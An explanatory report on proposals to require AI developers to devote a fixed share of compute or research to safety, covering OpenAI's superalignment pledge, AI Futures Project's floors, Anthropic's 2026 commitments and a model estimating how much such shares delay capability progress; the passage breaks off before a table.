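# Mandated safety shares of AI compute and releases, and their effect on capability progress

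## What is a mandated safety share, and what could it slow?

A mandated safety share is a legal duty on AI developers to devote a fixed fraction of their compute, their research or their released systems to safety. Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips over a period, which developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Suppose a developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research (training stronger models and testing methods that make models stronger), 5 percent into safety research (work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm) and 45 percent into customer inference (running existing models for outside users). If a regulator orders it to raise the safety research share to 25 percent, the extra 20 points must come from capability research, customer inference or both. Whether the order slows AI progress depends largely on how much comes from capability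 research.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Gan (2026), models one frontier developer, a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. The paper assumes the 50/5/45 split as a convenient starting point and does not measure it. Real figures are scarce, though Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to publish some. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to follow. Anthropic also filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that, on the filing's figures, at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year went on serving paying customers. A real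 developer may therefore sell a good deal less of its compute than Gan's starting split assumes.

### Where the 20 points can come from

The three uses compete for the same chips. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool, and a chip that works on safety is a chip that neither serves customers nor trains a stronger model. (The chips are not perfectly interchangeable. As Gan notes, the filing also warns that leased or dedicated hardware may fit the company's needs badly if those needs change.)

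If the developer has 100 units of compute and takes the 20 extra units for safety from customers, the split becomes 50 for capability research, 25 for safety and 25 for customers. If it takes them from capability research, the split becomes 30 for capability research, 25 for safety and 45 for customers. The developer can also take some from each.

The third source is new chips. To keep 50 units for capability research and 45 for customers, the developer must expand its total to about 126.7 units, so that those 95 units make up 75 percent of it. That means adding nearly 27 units, not 20, and putting all of them into safety research, which grows from 5 units to almost 32.

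A developer avoids diverting compute from research and customers only if it meets the safety share with chips it buys because of the rule. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, the rate at which Anthropic's compute spending grew between mid-2025 and mid-2026, so 27 extra units arrive in about two months. But the developer would have bought those chips without the rule and divided them between research and customers, so giving them to safety still takes compute from those uses.

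Such chips are hard to get quickly. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that developers have to book much of their capacity years in advance, before they know how much their customers will use. Anthropic can buy compute at short notice when demand exceeds its supply, but Tom's Hardware reports that it usually pays more per unit. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. In the short run, though, a developer can get more of this compute only by taking it from someone else who is using it.

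### What the share is a share of

A safety-share rule can apply to compute, to a research or training budget, or to the systems a developer releases. Compute attracts regulators because they can count it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are physical, that large clusters of them are easy to detect, and that their output is easy to measure, report and verify. Data and algorithms, the other main technical inputs to AI, are easy to copy and share.

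A share of compute is a poor measure of safety effort, however. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) relays Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. Fifty people checking a model's behaviour for signs of deception may cost a great deal in salaries but hardly anything in chips. A share of the research budget would include those salaries. Gan cites a precedent for each kind of share: OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, over four years, and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

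The base matters as much as the percentage. Suppose the regulator in the opening case had asked for 25 percent of *research* compute, excluding customer inference. Capability and safety research together use 55 units, and a quarter of that is 13.75, so the developer would need to move only 8.75 units to safety research instead of 20. Though it would be an odd business decision, the developer could even meet the letter of the rule without any new safety work, by cutting capability research from 50 units to 15 and selling the other 35 to customers. The existing 5 units of safety research would then be a quarter of the remaining 20.

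A share of released systems works differently because it doesn't require a developer to redirect any particular amount of compute. The rule might require that one in four of the models a developer releases meet certain safety criteria. The developer could comply by making an existing model safer, adding a few modest models that pass easily, or holding back a model that fails while continuing to use it internally.

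Governments can influence any of these targets in several ways. A safety floor is a legal minimum for the share. A subsidy pays part of the cost of safety work and lets developers choose how much to do. A tax charges developers for compute or products that do not count as safety-oriented, and also lets them choose the amount. A tradeable safety credit certifies safety work or output above a developer's requirement, and another developer can buy it to meet its own requirement.

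### Why developers may do too little unprompted

If one developer moves 20 percentage points of its compute into safety and a rival does not, the developer's next model arrives later or its customers get less, and the rival gains the lead or the sales. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the performance, compute or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer.

The benefits spread much more widely. If the work lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, it also protects the rival's customers and people who have never used an AI system. If the developer publishes a good method for catching a model that hides its intentions, every competitor can use it. As with pollution control and basic research, a company that weighs the full cost against only its own benefit will do less than would be best for everyone.

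The evidence on how far this describes actual developers is indirect. Anthropic states in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply and that its strategy puts frontier research first. Gan infers that the company turns away paying customers to keep chips in research, and so values a unit of research compute above the revenue that unit would earn. Part of that value lies in staying ahead of rivals, which is worth much more to Anthropic than to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the same filing to mean that the company will slow its frontier work only if the whole industry does.

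Developers also have private reasons to be careful. A model that causes serious harm drives away customers and invites lawsuits, and Anthropic says in the filing that it has delayed some releases so that its safety measures could keep up. The argument explains why developers would be likely to spend too little on safety, but it doesn't measure a shortfall, so it cannot show that 25 percent is the right share or even that 5 percent is too low.

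Someone might prefer a legal rule to a voluntary pledge because, if every frontier developer must give up the same 20 points, none of them falls behind the others by complying. They may still fall behind developers the rule does not cover.

### Two things that could slow down

People who ask whether a safety share would slow AI often mean different things. Some mean frontier capability, which is what the strongest existing AI system can do, whether or not its developer has released it. Others mean service output, which is the total useful work that AI systems do for customers. Service output depends on how good the available models are and how much compute there is to run them. Gan writes it as the product of model quality, the share of compute that serves customers and the total stock of compute.

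The opening case pulls the two apart. The units in the table are percentages of the developer's original compute.

| Who pays | Capability research | Safety research | Customer inference | Frontier capability | Service output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before the rule) | 50 | 5 | 45 | old path | old path |
| Customers | 50 | 25 | 25 | old path | falls at once |
| Capability research | 30 | 25 | 45 | arrives later | holds at first, then lags as better models come late |
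| Extra chips | 50 | 31.7 | 45 | old path | old path |

If the safety share comes entirely out of the compute that serves customers, frontier capabilities advance exactly as before, but customer compute falls from 45 units to 25, a cut of 44 percent. The loss in value is smaller if customers drop their least useful tasks first. It is about 25 percent under Gan's assumption that value grows with the square root of quantity. The square root is a modelling choice, and nobody has measured this relationship for a real developer over the long run.

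When the safety share is taken from capability research, today's customers notice nothing, but they get better models later. The frontier slows less than proportionally. In Gan's calibration, even halving capability research makes 18 months of progress take only about four months longer.

In Anthropic's real accounts, serving paying customers takes 27 percent of compute spending. If a safety share took 20 points from that, customers would keep 7, roughly a quarter of what they had. (The comparison is rough because these are shares of spending and chips differ in price.) A developer in that position would almost certainly take most of the compute from research instead, so the rule would slow frontier progress, unlike in the opening case.

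Not everyone sees a slower frontier as a drawback. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes combining a safety floor with a much larger floor for customer inference in order to slow the frontier. A hospital or software firm that rents models may care far more about service output than about frontier progress.

### Four routes from the rule to the result

The table covers only the first route, diversion, in which compute moves from one job to another. Its effect depends on who gives up the compute and whether any compute moves at all, since a developer can report existing or unrelated work as safety work (relabelling).

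Spillover works in the opposite direction. Some safety research makes models more capable, so part of the diverted compute still advances the frontier. The two kinds of work are hard enough to separate that Anthropic had to adopt a convention. The Reuters reporter Soni writes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that the company counts work that advances both aims equally as capability work. If spillover is large, a given share slows progress less than the table implies. The extra capability may also bring new dangers.

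The rule could also affect progress in a third way, by changing total investment. Before the rule, 95 of every 100 chips in the opening case did work that the developer wanted for commercial reasons; afterwards 75 do. If the extra safety research brings in no money, each unit of commercial work now needs about 27 percent more hardware. The developer might buy fewer chips, since each one earns less, or buy more to keep up its old pace. Theory alone does not settle which. Either response would take time. Tom's Hardware adds up roughly $800 billion of compute contracts in Anthropic's filing, and the company cannot end most of them unless the supplier defaults or breaches its terms. Gan leaves out this effect and takes compute growth as given.

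Finally, both frontier research and customers can move to developers outside the rule, such as companies in another country or firms too small for the law to cover. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped advancing altogether, which gives an American rule some, but limited, room to slow progress. Customers could leave much sooner. If those who lose service under the rule rent a slightly weaker model from a company the rule doesn't cover, total service output might hardly fall, and a larger part of it would come from developers with no safety floor.

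## Who has proposed safety shares, and how much do developers devote to safety now?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a safety share in July 2023. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, committed 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then to safety research over the next four years. A new team, led by OpenAI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, a problem the company called "superalignment".

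The words "to date" tied the promise to the amount of compute OpenAI had in July 2023, when the industry's compute was growing very fast. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units then and its total doubled every year, which is slower than the six-month doubling that Gan uses for Anthropic. A team that received 20 units of capacity every year would have had a fifth of the company's compute at the start, 5 percent by mid-2025 and 1.25 percent by mid-2027, when the four years run out. The promise could also have meant 20 units for the whole period, which would give the team 5 a year. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement which it meant.

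The team does not appear to have received its 20 percent on the more generous reading. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike, who had run the team, wrote publicly that it had at times been "struggling for compute". A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to the promised level. Kahn's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team, were anonymous, but Leike had complained of the same shortage under his own name. OpenAI is not known to have published figures that would settle the matter.

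In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted on 1 August that the company was committed to allocating at least "20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI also told the senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work throughout the company, not the work of one team.

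Altman's wording changed the promise at both ends. The phrase about compute secured to date had gone, so a reader could take the 20 percent as a share of everything OpenAI owned or rented. On the doubling assumption above, that would come to 80 units by mid-2025 instead of 20. But the list of things that counted had grown as well, from one research problem to every safety effort in the company. A large developer runs a lot of those anyway, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, tests before each release and monitors that look for misuse. (It is also possible that Altman did not mean to change the base at all. "Across the entire company" describes the safety efforts more naturally than the computing resources, and he presented the post as a repeat of the earlier promise.)

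Nobody outside OpenAI can establish that it ever moved a fifth of its compute to safety, so the episode provides little evidence about the effects of doing so. It is better evidence about pledges. OpenAI chose the base and decided what counted, and when the two sides disagreed about delivery, neither had a figure to cite.

### From a pledge to a legal floor

The next well-known proposal was for a larger share, this time of money. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. That is good evidence that the field was small, but it doesn't show that the share should be a third, and the paper did not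 derive the fraction from an estimate of how much safety work would be enough. The fraction is best read as a judgement by eminent researchers that safety deserves effort on roughly the scale of capability research.

A fixed fraction can also apply to a single training run. The developer would reserve, say, 5 percent of the run's compute for evaluating the resulting model. This reserve conveniently grows with the size of the model, but it leaves out safety research done between runs.

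The most detailed proposal for a legal minimum came in August 2026 from AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI work. The letter did not propose any compute shares. AI Futures Project spent most of a week drafting rules based on the request, and describes the results as tentative.

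The group would have the government set two minimums, each a share of a company's whole compute:

- at least 70 percent for customer inference
- at least 25 percent for "transparent" safety research, meaning that the company publishes the results and, with some exceptions, the code

That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. It would not be allowed to train its models on data from the customer side, since otherwise the 70 percent would also contribute to research.

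Applied to the 50/5/45 split from Gan's model, these floors would cut capability research by nine-tenths, increase safety research fivefold and give customers over 50% more compute. Unlike in the opening case, the regulator decides which use loses compute, and all of the loss falls on capability research. AI Futures Project notes that the customer minimum alone would be enough to slow the frontier. The safety floor is meant to direct some of the freed compute to research on the risks.

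The group's eventual target is 25 percent, but it would begin with a floor of around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the reserved compute produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the floor. In the meantime, the government and companies would run pilots with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

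The full floors would take effect around the time AI systems can fully automate software engineering. AI Futures Project defines this as the point when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up its AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow frontier AI development sharply before then, but they all support starting the pilots immediately.

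They also do not regard compute shares as the ideal rule. They would prefer a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe that each company may run, as judged by outside assessors, if a government could administer it well. Compute shares are attractive because an auditor needs much less judgement to check them. The group's other two options are a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models and a limit on how advanced a model companies may use for their own AI research.

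By November the group's emphasis had moved. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argued that the first step should be regular company reports on compute use, checked by outside auditors. A week later, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed adding a cap on the share of compute that may go to capability research. They roughly estimate, there and on the group's blog, that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent disaster and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

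Unlike a safety floor, a cap on capability research does not require a developer to spend any compute on safety. A developer under a 15 percent cap could give the other 85 percent of its compute to customers and do no extra safety work. In an illustration that Dean and Larsen use, an imaginary company devotes about two-thirds of its compute to capability research, 19 percent to customers and 4 percent to other research before the cap. After the cap, capability research takes 20 percent and customers take 51 percent. Other research, which includes safety, reaches only 11 percent, less than half of the 25 percent that the August floor would have required.

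### Whether to wait for a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, does not propose a specific percentage. It wants policymakers to first specify which kinds of automated AI research (research that AI systems carry out themselves) are likely to pose severe risks, and to set thresholds for them. Only if developers crossed a threshold would the government encourage them to move compute and staff out of the dangerous activity. Much as in the AI Futures plan, those resources would go to customers and new applications, or to research that makes AI safer. IFP also includes work that makes society more resilient to AI. It describes the government's role as "incentivizing" the move, which could mean a subsidy as well as an order.

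IFP is cautious partly because more capable AI could bring faster economic growth and new treatments for diseases, and it insists that slowing it would be a serious decision. It is also cautious because, although it accepts that developers are rapidly automating their research, it finds much less evidence that this automation is speeding up capability progress in general. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its recent Mythos models had started a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

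Newer evidence leans towards the first of these. An Associated Press report, published by WPXI as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes a review of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR, which had access to internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI. However, well-specified tasks are the easier part of research, and one company's internal pace may not match that of other frontier developers. The finding makes it more urgent to decide where a threshold should lie, but it doesn't show that anyone has crossed it.

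IFP also lists tests that a policy should pass for governments to adopt it while the risks remain uncertain. A 5 percent safety floor would do reasonably well on some of them. It would do little harm if the danger proved imaginary, and it would not put careful developers at a disadvantage, because every frontier developer would face the same floor. It also need not slow the spread of existing AI to customers if the compute came out of research. It does less well on IFP's test that a policy target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, because a flat share applies to a company whether it is automating its own research or building a better translation tool.

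AI Futures Project answers that a government that waits may never act. It may change its mind, or agree that AI has passed one milestone only after AI has passed a more dangerous one. Early pilots also give auditors and companies practice before mistakes have serious consequences. These reasons seem to support pilots strongly but offer rather weak support for any particular percentage. The two groups are closer than their proposals suggest, since AI Futures Project also ties its full floors to a capability milestone and IFP also wants preparation to start immediately. They disagree about whether developers should have to move any compute during that preparation.

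### What developers devote to safety now

The most useful current figure comes from Anthropic, where safety work took about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research in one sample week in July, as Soni reported in September 2026. For research that AI carried out itself, the safety share was about 12 percent. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the same shares.

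Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, merged the two figures into a range, reporting that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources, depending on the type of research, went toward safety monitoring. The 6 and 12 percent are shares of two different totals, neither of which includes the compute that serves customers, so they don't form a range for the whole company. Monitoring is also only one kind of safety work. Comparing "6 to 12 percent" with a proposed floor of 25 percent of all compute makes the gap look smaller than it is.

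The figures need a common base to be comparable. Suppose a developer uses 70 of its 100 units of compute for research, an assumption chosen to fit loosely with the spending figures in Anthropic's filing. Suppose also that it divides its research budget in the same way as its research compute.

| Figure or proposal | As stated | Safety compute out of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% of research compute | about 4 |
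| AI Futures Project, starting floor | 5% of all compute | 5 |
| OpenAI's 2024 wording, read as a share of everything | 20% of computing resources | 20 |
| Bengio and colleagues | one-third of research budgets | about 23 |
| AI Futures Project, full floor | 25% of all compute | 25 |

On these assumptions, the starting floor would require hardly more from Anthropic than it already reports, although the company would have to publish much more of the work for it to count. The full floor would require about six times as much. Gan's starting split also gives safety a slightly larger share than it has in present practice. Its 5 units of safety and 50 of capability research put safety at 9 percent of research compute, compared with 6 percent at Anthropic.

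The 6 percent figure covers a single week, and a large training run in that week would lower the safety share even if the amount of safety work stayed the same. Anthropic's strict convention for work that serves both safety and capabilities also lowers the figure. Anthropic measured itself, but it promises in its post on the measurements to let outside evaluators monitor these metrics from inside the company. It also expects the numbers to change if the industry coordinates on a slower pace.

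Even so, the figure is a large improvement on what came before it. Only days earlier, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic, which he runs, had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. That may well be true of its staff, since safety research often needs many people and few chips, but 6 percent of research compute would not usually be called substantial.

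The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Second-hand reports describe it moving 5 to 10 percent of its compute from training to safety. If they are right, the transfer is substantial, comparable in size to the total safety share Anthropic reports. But the reports don't give OpenAI's starting share, and a company that moves 5 points could end up at 6 percent or at 25. OpenAI's total safety share is therefore unknown, and the reported figure cannot go in the table.

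### Anthropic's commitments of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced measures that it expressed in numbers of weeks and people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented them as first steps towards rules that he wants governments to adopt for every frontier developer.

Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and began building computing systems that better protect its models from theft. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo de la* reports that more than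 100 employees moved from its main capability teams to alignment (making models behave as people intend) and security.

This is hard to convert into a share of compute, because the chips that would have started pretraining in November could spend the six weeks running safety experiments, serving customers, or testing ideas that make the January run more productive. In the last case, the developer would later recover some of the lost time. The transfer of staff is probably a better sign of a change in effort, but nobody can turn 100 transfers into a percentage without knowing how many people already worked on safety.

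Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days after training a model before using it for capability research on the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, which La Nación puts at 60 to 90 days. In August, AI Futures Project had suggested a similar wait of around nine months as an alternative to its compute floors. Such a rule doesn't dictate how developers allocate compute, but it slows the frontier by making them do their research with older, less capable assistants.

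Amodei's outline for legislation has five parts:

- mandatory risk assessments
- independent testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in each company
- a limit on how quickly AI systems can help build their successors
- a power to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels if safety and security have not kept up

None of them is a minimum share of compute. The last is closer to IFP's threshold than to AI Futures Project's floors, because a developer could spend any amount on safety as long as the results were good enough. A company that believes it is unusually good at safety research has an interest in a rule that rewards results over spending. Anthropic's recommendation of the rule may reflect that interest, though this does not make the rule worse.

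### The legal position

No known law requires AI developers to devote a fixed share of their compute, research budget or released systems to safety, and no known bill would require it. The proposals above are all recommendations from researchers and think tanks, and OpenAI's 20 percent was a voluntary promise.

Existing laws regulate what developers do and disclose. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft. Complying with either law might take a good deal of compute, but neither sets an amount, so a company that found a way to comply using less could put the rest into capability research.

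The US federal government has shown little interest in going further. Ghaffary reports that after Amodei's September essay, President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. Anthropic and several other leading developers later signed an agreement with him to police themselves. AI Futures Project believes the government could already, with almost no preparation, order companies to slow down, though it concedes that some of the group's proposals may need approval from Congress.

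The law may require developers to disclose their safety share before it requires a minimum. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put audited reports of their compute use in the frameworks that SB 53 already makes them publish, and later move them to financial statements or a dedicated regulation, where a false report would carry heavier penalties. Under that arrangement, a developer could legally devote 1 percent of its compute to safety, but it would have to publish the number.

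## How much does capability progress slow when compute moves to safety?

No frontier developer appears to have moved a fifth of its compute into safety research and reported the effect on its other work. Estimates of the slowdown therefore come from mathematical models, and the most explicit is Gan's, the source of the 50/5/45 split in the opening case. Gan's paper is a single-author preprint, and most of the model's parameters are assumptions or judgements taken from other sources. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for having checked the output. The formula for the delay is short enough to check by hand. Any delays below that don't come directly from the paper were calculated from that formula and depend on all of its assumptions.

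### From compute shares to a completion date

The model covers a future period of very fast progress, from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period lasts 18 months if the developer keeps its original split. Gan took the start point, end point and 18-month figure from a worked example by AI Futures Project. The model doesn't describe today's development, in which human researchers still do much of the work.

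The developer's total compute, K, doubles every six months, so by month 18 it has eight times what it started with. It puts a share x into capability research and divides the rest between safety research and customer inference. Frontier capability then advances at this pace:

pace = φ × (x × K)^e

Here φ is the research ability of the developer's best model so far. It rises tenfold over the period, since each model helps to build the next. The exponent e measures how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. If e were 1, halving the compute for capability research would halve the pace. Gan sets e at 0.5, so halving the compute reduces the pace to about 71 percent of what it was.

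To reach any given capability level, the developer has to accumulate a fixed amount of research effort, meaning (x × K)^e added up over time. With e at 0.5, a constant share of the growing compute produces twice as much effort every 12 months. If the developer changes its research share at the start and then holds it constant, the period lasts T months:

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / m)

In this formula m is the square root of the new research share divided by the old one. The 1.83 is 2^(18/12) − 1, and it stands for the effort that a full-speed developer accumulates in 18 months. If the share doesn't change, m is 1 and T is 18. (For other values of e, each 12 becomes 6/e and the square root becomes the power e.)

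### The delay from a 25 percent floor

If the regulator raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent and all of the added compute comes from serving customers, capability research stays at 50 percent, m stays at 1, and every capability arrives on its original date. Under Gan's square-root assumption, service output falls by 25 percent. Over 18 months, that equals losing about four and a half months of average service.

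Suppose the compute comes from capability research instead, whose share falls from 50 to 30 percent. Then m is √(30/50), or 0.775, and T is 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/0.775), or 21.0 months, so the developer finishes about three months late. If the developer takes 10 percentage points from each use, it finishes 1.3 months late, and customers lose about 12 percent of their service at any given level of model quality.

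Cutting the compute for capability research by two-fifths causes a delay of only three months, partly because e is low and partly because compute is growing. With growth, the slowed developer has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages of the work. If compute stayed constant, the same cut would stretch 18 months of work to more than 23.

In this model, compute growth also limits the delay to at most 4.4 months, whatever the value of e and however long the period lasts. Compute grows by two-thirds in that time, after which 30 percent of the total is as much as 50 percent was at the start. Even if the developer made no progress during those 4.4 months, it could then follow the full-speed path exactly, 4.4 months late.

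The table gives the delay at completion for several cuts. Each column resets the model so that the full-speed period still takes 18 months.

| Capability research falls from 50% to | Delay if e = 0.3 | Delay if e = 0.5 | Delay if e = 1 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 13.9 |
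| 5% | 11.0 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

Moving compute to safety delays capability progress more when capability work has less compute left. Cutting capability work's share from 50 to 40 percent delays completion by 1.3 months, while cutting it from 10 to 5 percent adds about five months, despite moving half as much compute.

Most of the delay also comes early. At full speed, the developer takes about 15 months to get through the first half of Gan's capability scale and only about three to get through the second, because by then its models are much better at research. With capability research at 30 percent, the developer reaches the halfway point 2.7 months later, and the second half takes 3.2 months instead of 2.9. A constant safety share therefore gives people more time before the most rapid progress but only about a week more during it.

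### How far to trust the three months

The calculation depends on three inputs: the growth of compute, the length of the period and e.

The growth rate has fairly good support from recent data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, which is a doubling every six months. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs also quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Gan calls this a fast case, since Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers and spending is not the same as chips.

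However, spending can also understate the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, an increase of about 2.4 times, while computing power more than quadrupled. Developers may not be able to sustain that growth. If compute doubled only once a year, the delay from the 20-point cut would be 3.9 months, and the ceiling would rise to almost nine months.

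The length of the period is a forecast, and a very uncertain one. Gan reports that the AI Futures Model, the forecasting model behind AI Futures Project's estimates, has published median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this stretch. The same forecasts give a one-in-ten chance that it takes longer than some date between 3.6 and 15.5 years, depending on whose settings the model uses. The delay changes much less than the period does. The 20-point cut costs 1.9 months if the full-speed period is 9 months and 3.9 months if it is 36. (Over much longer periods the formula stops being believable, because nobody's compute can double every six months for 15 years.)

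The weakest input is e, which Gan assumes to be 0.5 rather than estimating it from data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) discuss a closely related question in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They expect that compute shortages could dampen the acceleration from automated research, but they don't estimate by how much. They recommend that companies track how they distribute their compute and that governments set up a way to report this confidentially. If several developers reported their allocations alongside measures of capability progress, researchers could begin to estimate e from real changes.

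Epoch AI notes that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, not to final training runs. A developer that had to cut back could drop its least promising experiments, so its progress would fall proportionally less than its compute, which suggests that e is below 1. But in the period that Gan models, AI systems do most of the research themselves, so compute runs the researchers as well as the experiments. A cut would reduce both, which suggests a higher e than today's laboratories would imply. Given both considerations, 0.5 is a reasonable guess, but the table's range of about two to four months summarizes the evidence better than the single figure of three.

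The formula also omits several factors that could matter more than any of these inputs. Gan's developer has no commercial motives and doesn't buy more chips in response to the rule, and the rule doesn't change what its rivals do.

### The larger package from AI Futures Project

AI Futures Project's full floors would reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. The formula gives a delay of about 15 months. Some of the safety research would also make models more capable. AI Futures Project counts this spillover as equivalent to another 5 percent of compute for capability research, which raises the effective share to 10 percent and shortens the delay to about 10 months.

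These figures are much larger than three months, but a safety minimum alone wouldn't produce them. The customer minimum alone, with safety left at 5 percent, would cut capability research to 25 percent and delay completion by 4.1 months. The safety minimum alone would delay it by 3.0 months. Together they would delay it by 15.1 months, about twice the sum, because each takes compute from capability research that the other has already cut deeply.

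How much of the delay is attributed to each minimum depends on which is counted first. The customer minimum adds 12 months when counted after the safety minimum, while the safety minimum adds 11 when counted after the customer minimum. Averaging the two orders attributes a little over half of the delay to the customer minimum. People who cite the package as evidence that safety minimums greatly slow the frontier are therefore counting the effect of the customer minimum too. But a safety minimum that would cause little delay alone can cause more when combined with a customer minimum.

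The 15-month delay would exceed a limit in Gan's own model, which allows no capability to arrive more than 12 months late. The limit reflects the risk that a rival overtakes the developer, and is based on AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up. To stay within it, the developer must keep at least 7.7 percent of its compute in capability research. The package leaves 5 percent, so it meets the limit only if spillover is worth at least another 2.7 points, a little over half of what the group assumes.

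AI Futures Project made its own projections of the package with the AI Futures Model, using the median settings of two of its forecasters and starting the floors at the milestone where Gan's period begins. It concludes that most of the extra time from constant compute shares comes at relatively low capability levels. It considers this a serious weakness because it thinks extra time is most useful late in the process, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

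Gan's formula gives the same pattern. With capability research at 5 percent, about 14 of the 15 months of delay come in the first half of the capability scale. The second half takes four months instead of three. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but it is weak independent confirmation because Gan took so many inputs from the same group.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research would delay progress by about a year. For the same cap, Gan's formula gives 7.4 months if capability research starts at 50 percent, or a little over nine months if it starts at two-thirds, as in Dean and Larsen's illustration. The comparison is rough because their cap would probably begin some time before the period Gan models, so the estimates needn't match, but both imply that a cut of this size would delay progress by many months.

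### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

A regulator who only wanted to protect the pace of capability progress would take all the compute from customers. Gan considers a regulator who wants to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe as much as possible for a given loss of service output. Taking compute from capability research also hurts customers, so the regulator can compare the two sources by how much service output is lost. Slower research means that customers get better models later. They may also have to wait for extra compute, since in Gan's model the developer no longer needs capability research once it reaches the end of the capability scale and can give that compute to customers.

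This second loss can be surprisingly large. In the 20-point case, customers lose about 25 percent of 18 months' service if the rule takes the compute directly from them. If capability research gives it up instead, customers keep their share of compute but can lose more than twice as much service. A numerical calculation with Gan's service formula gives a loss of nearly 60 percent if all the compute that research would have released can serve customers at once. The loss is about 30 percent if none of it can.

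Gan finds that, on balance, moving a point of compute to safety removes 25 percent more risk if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Safety gains the same compute either way, but taking it from capability research also slows capability progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability arrives. Slower progress also means spending longer at each level of danger, which offsets some of the benefit.

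Whether that advantage outweighs the extra downside depends on what happens to the freed compute. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety when the developer already devotes 14.8 percent to it. A service unit is Gan's index of value to customers, and full-speed service over the 18 months comes to about 31 units.

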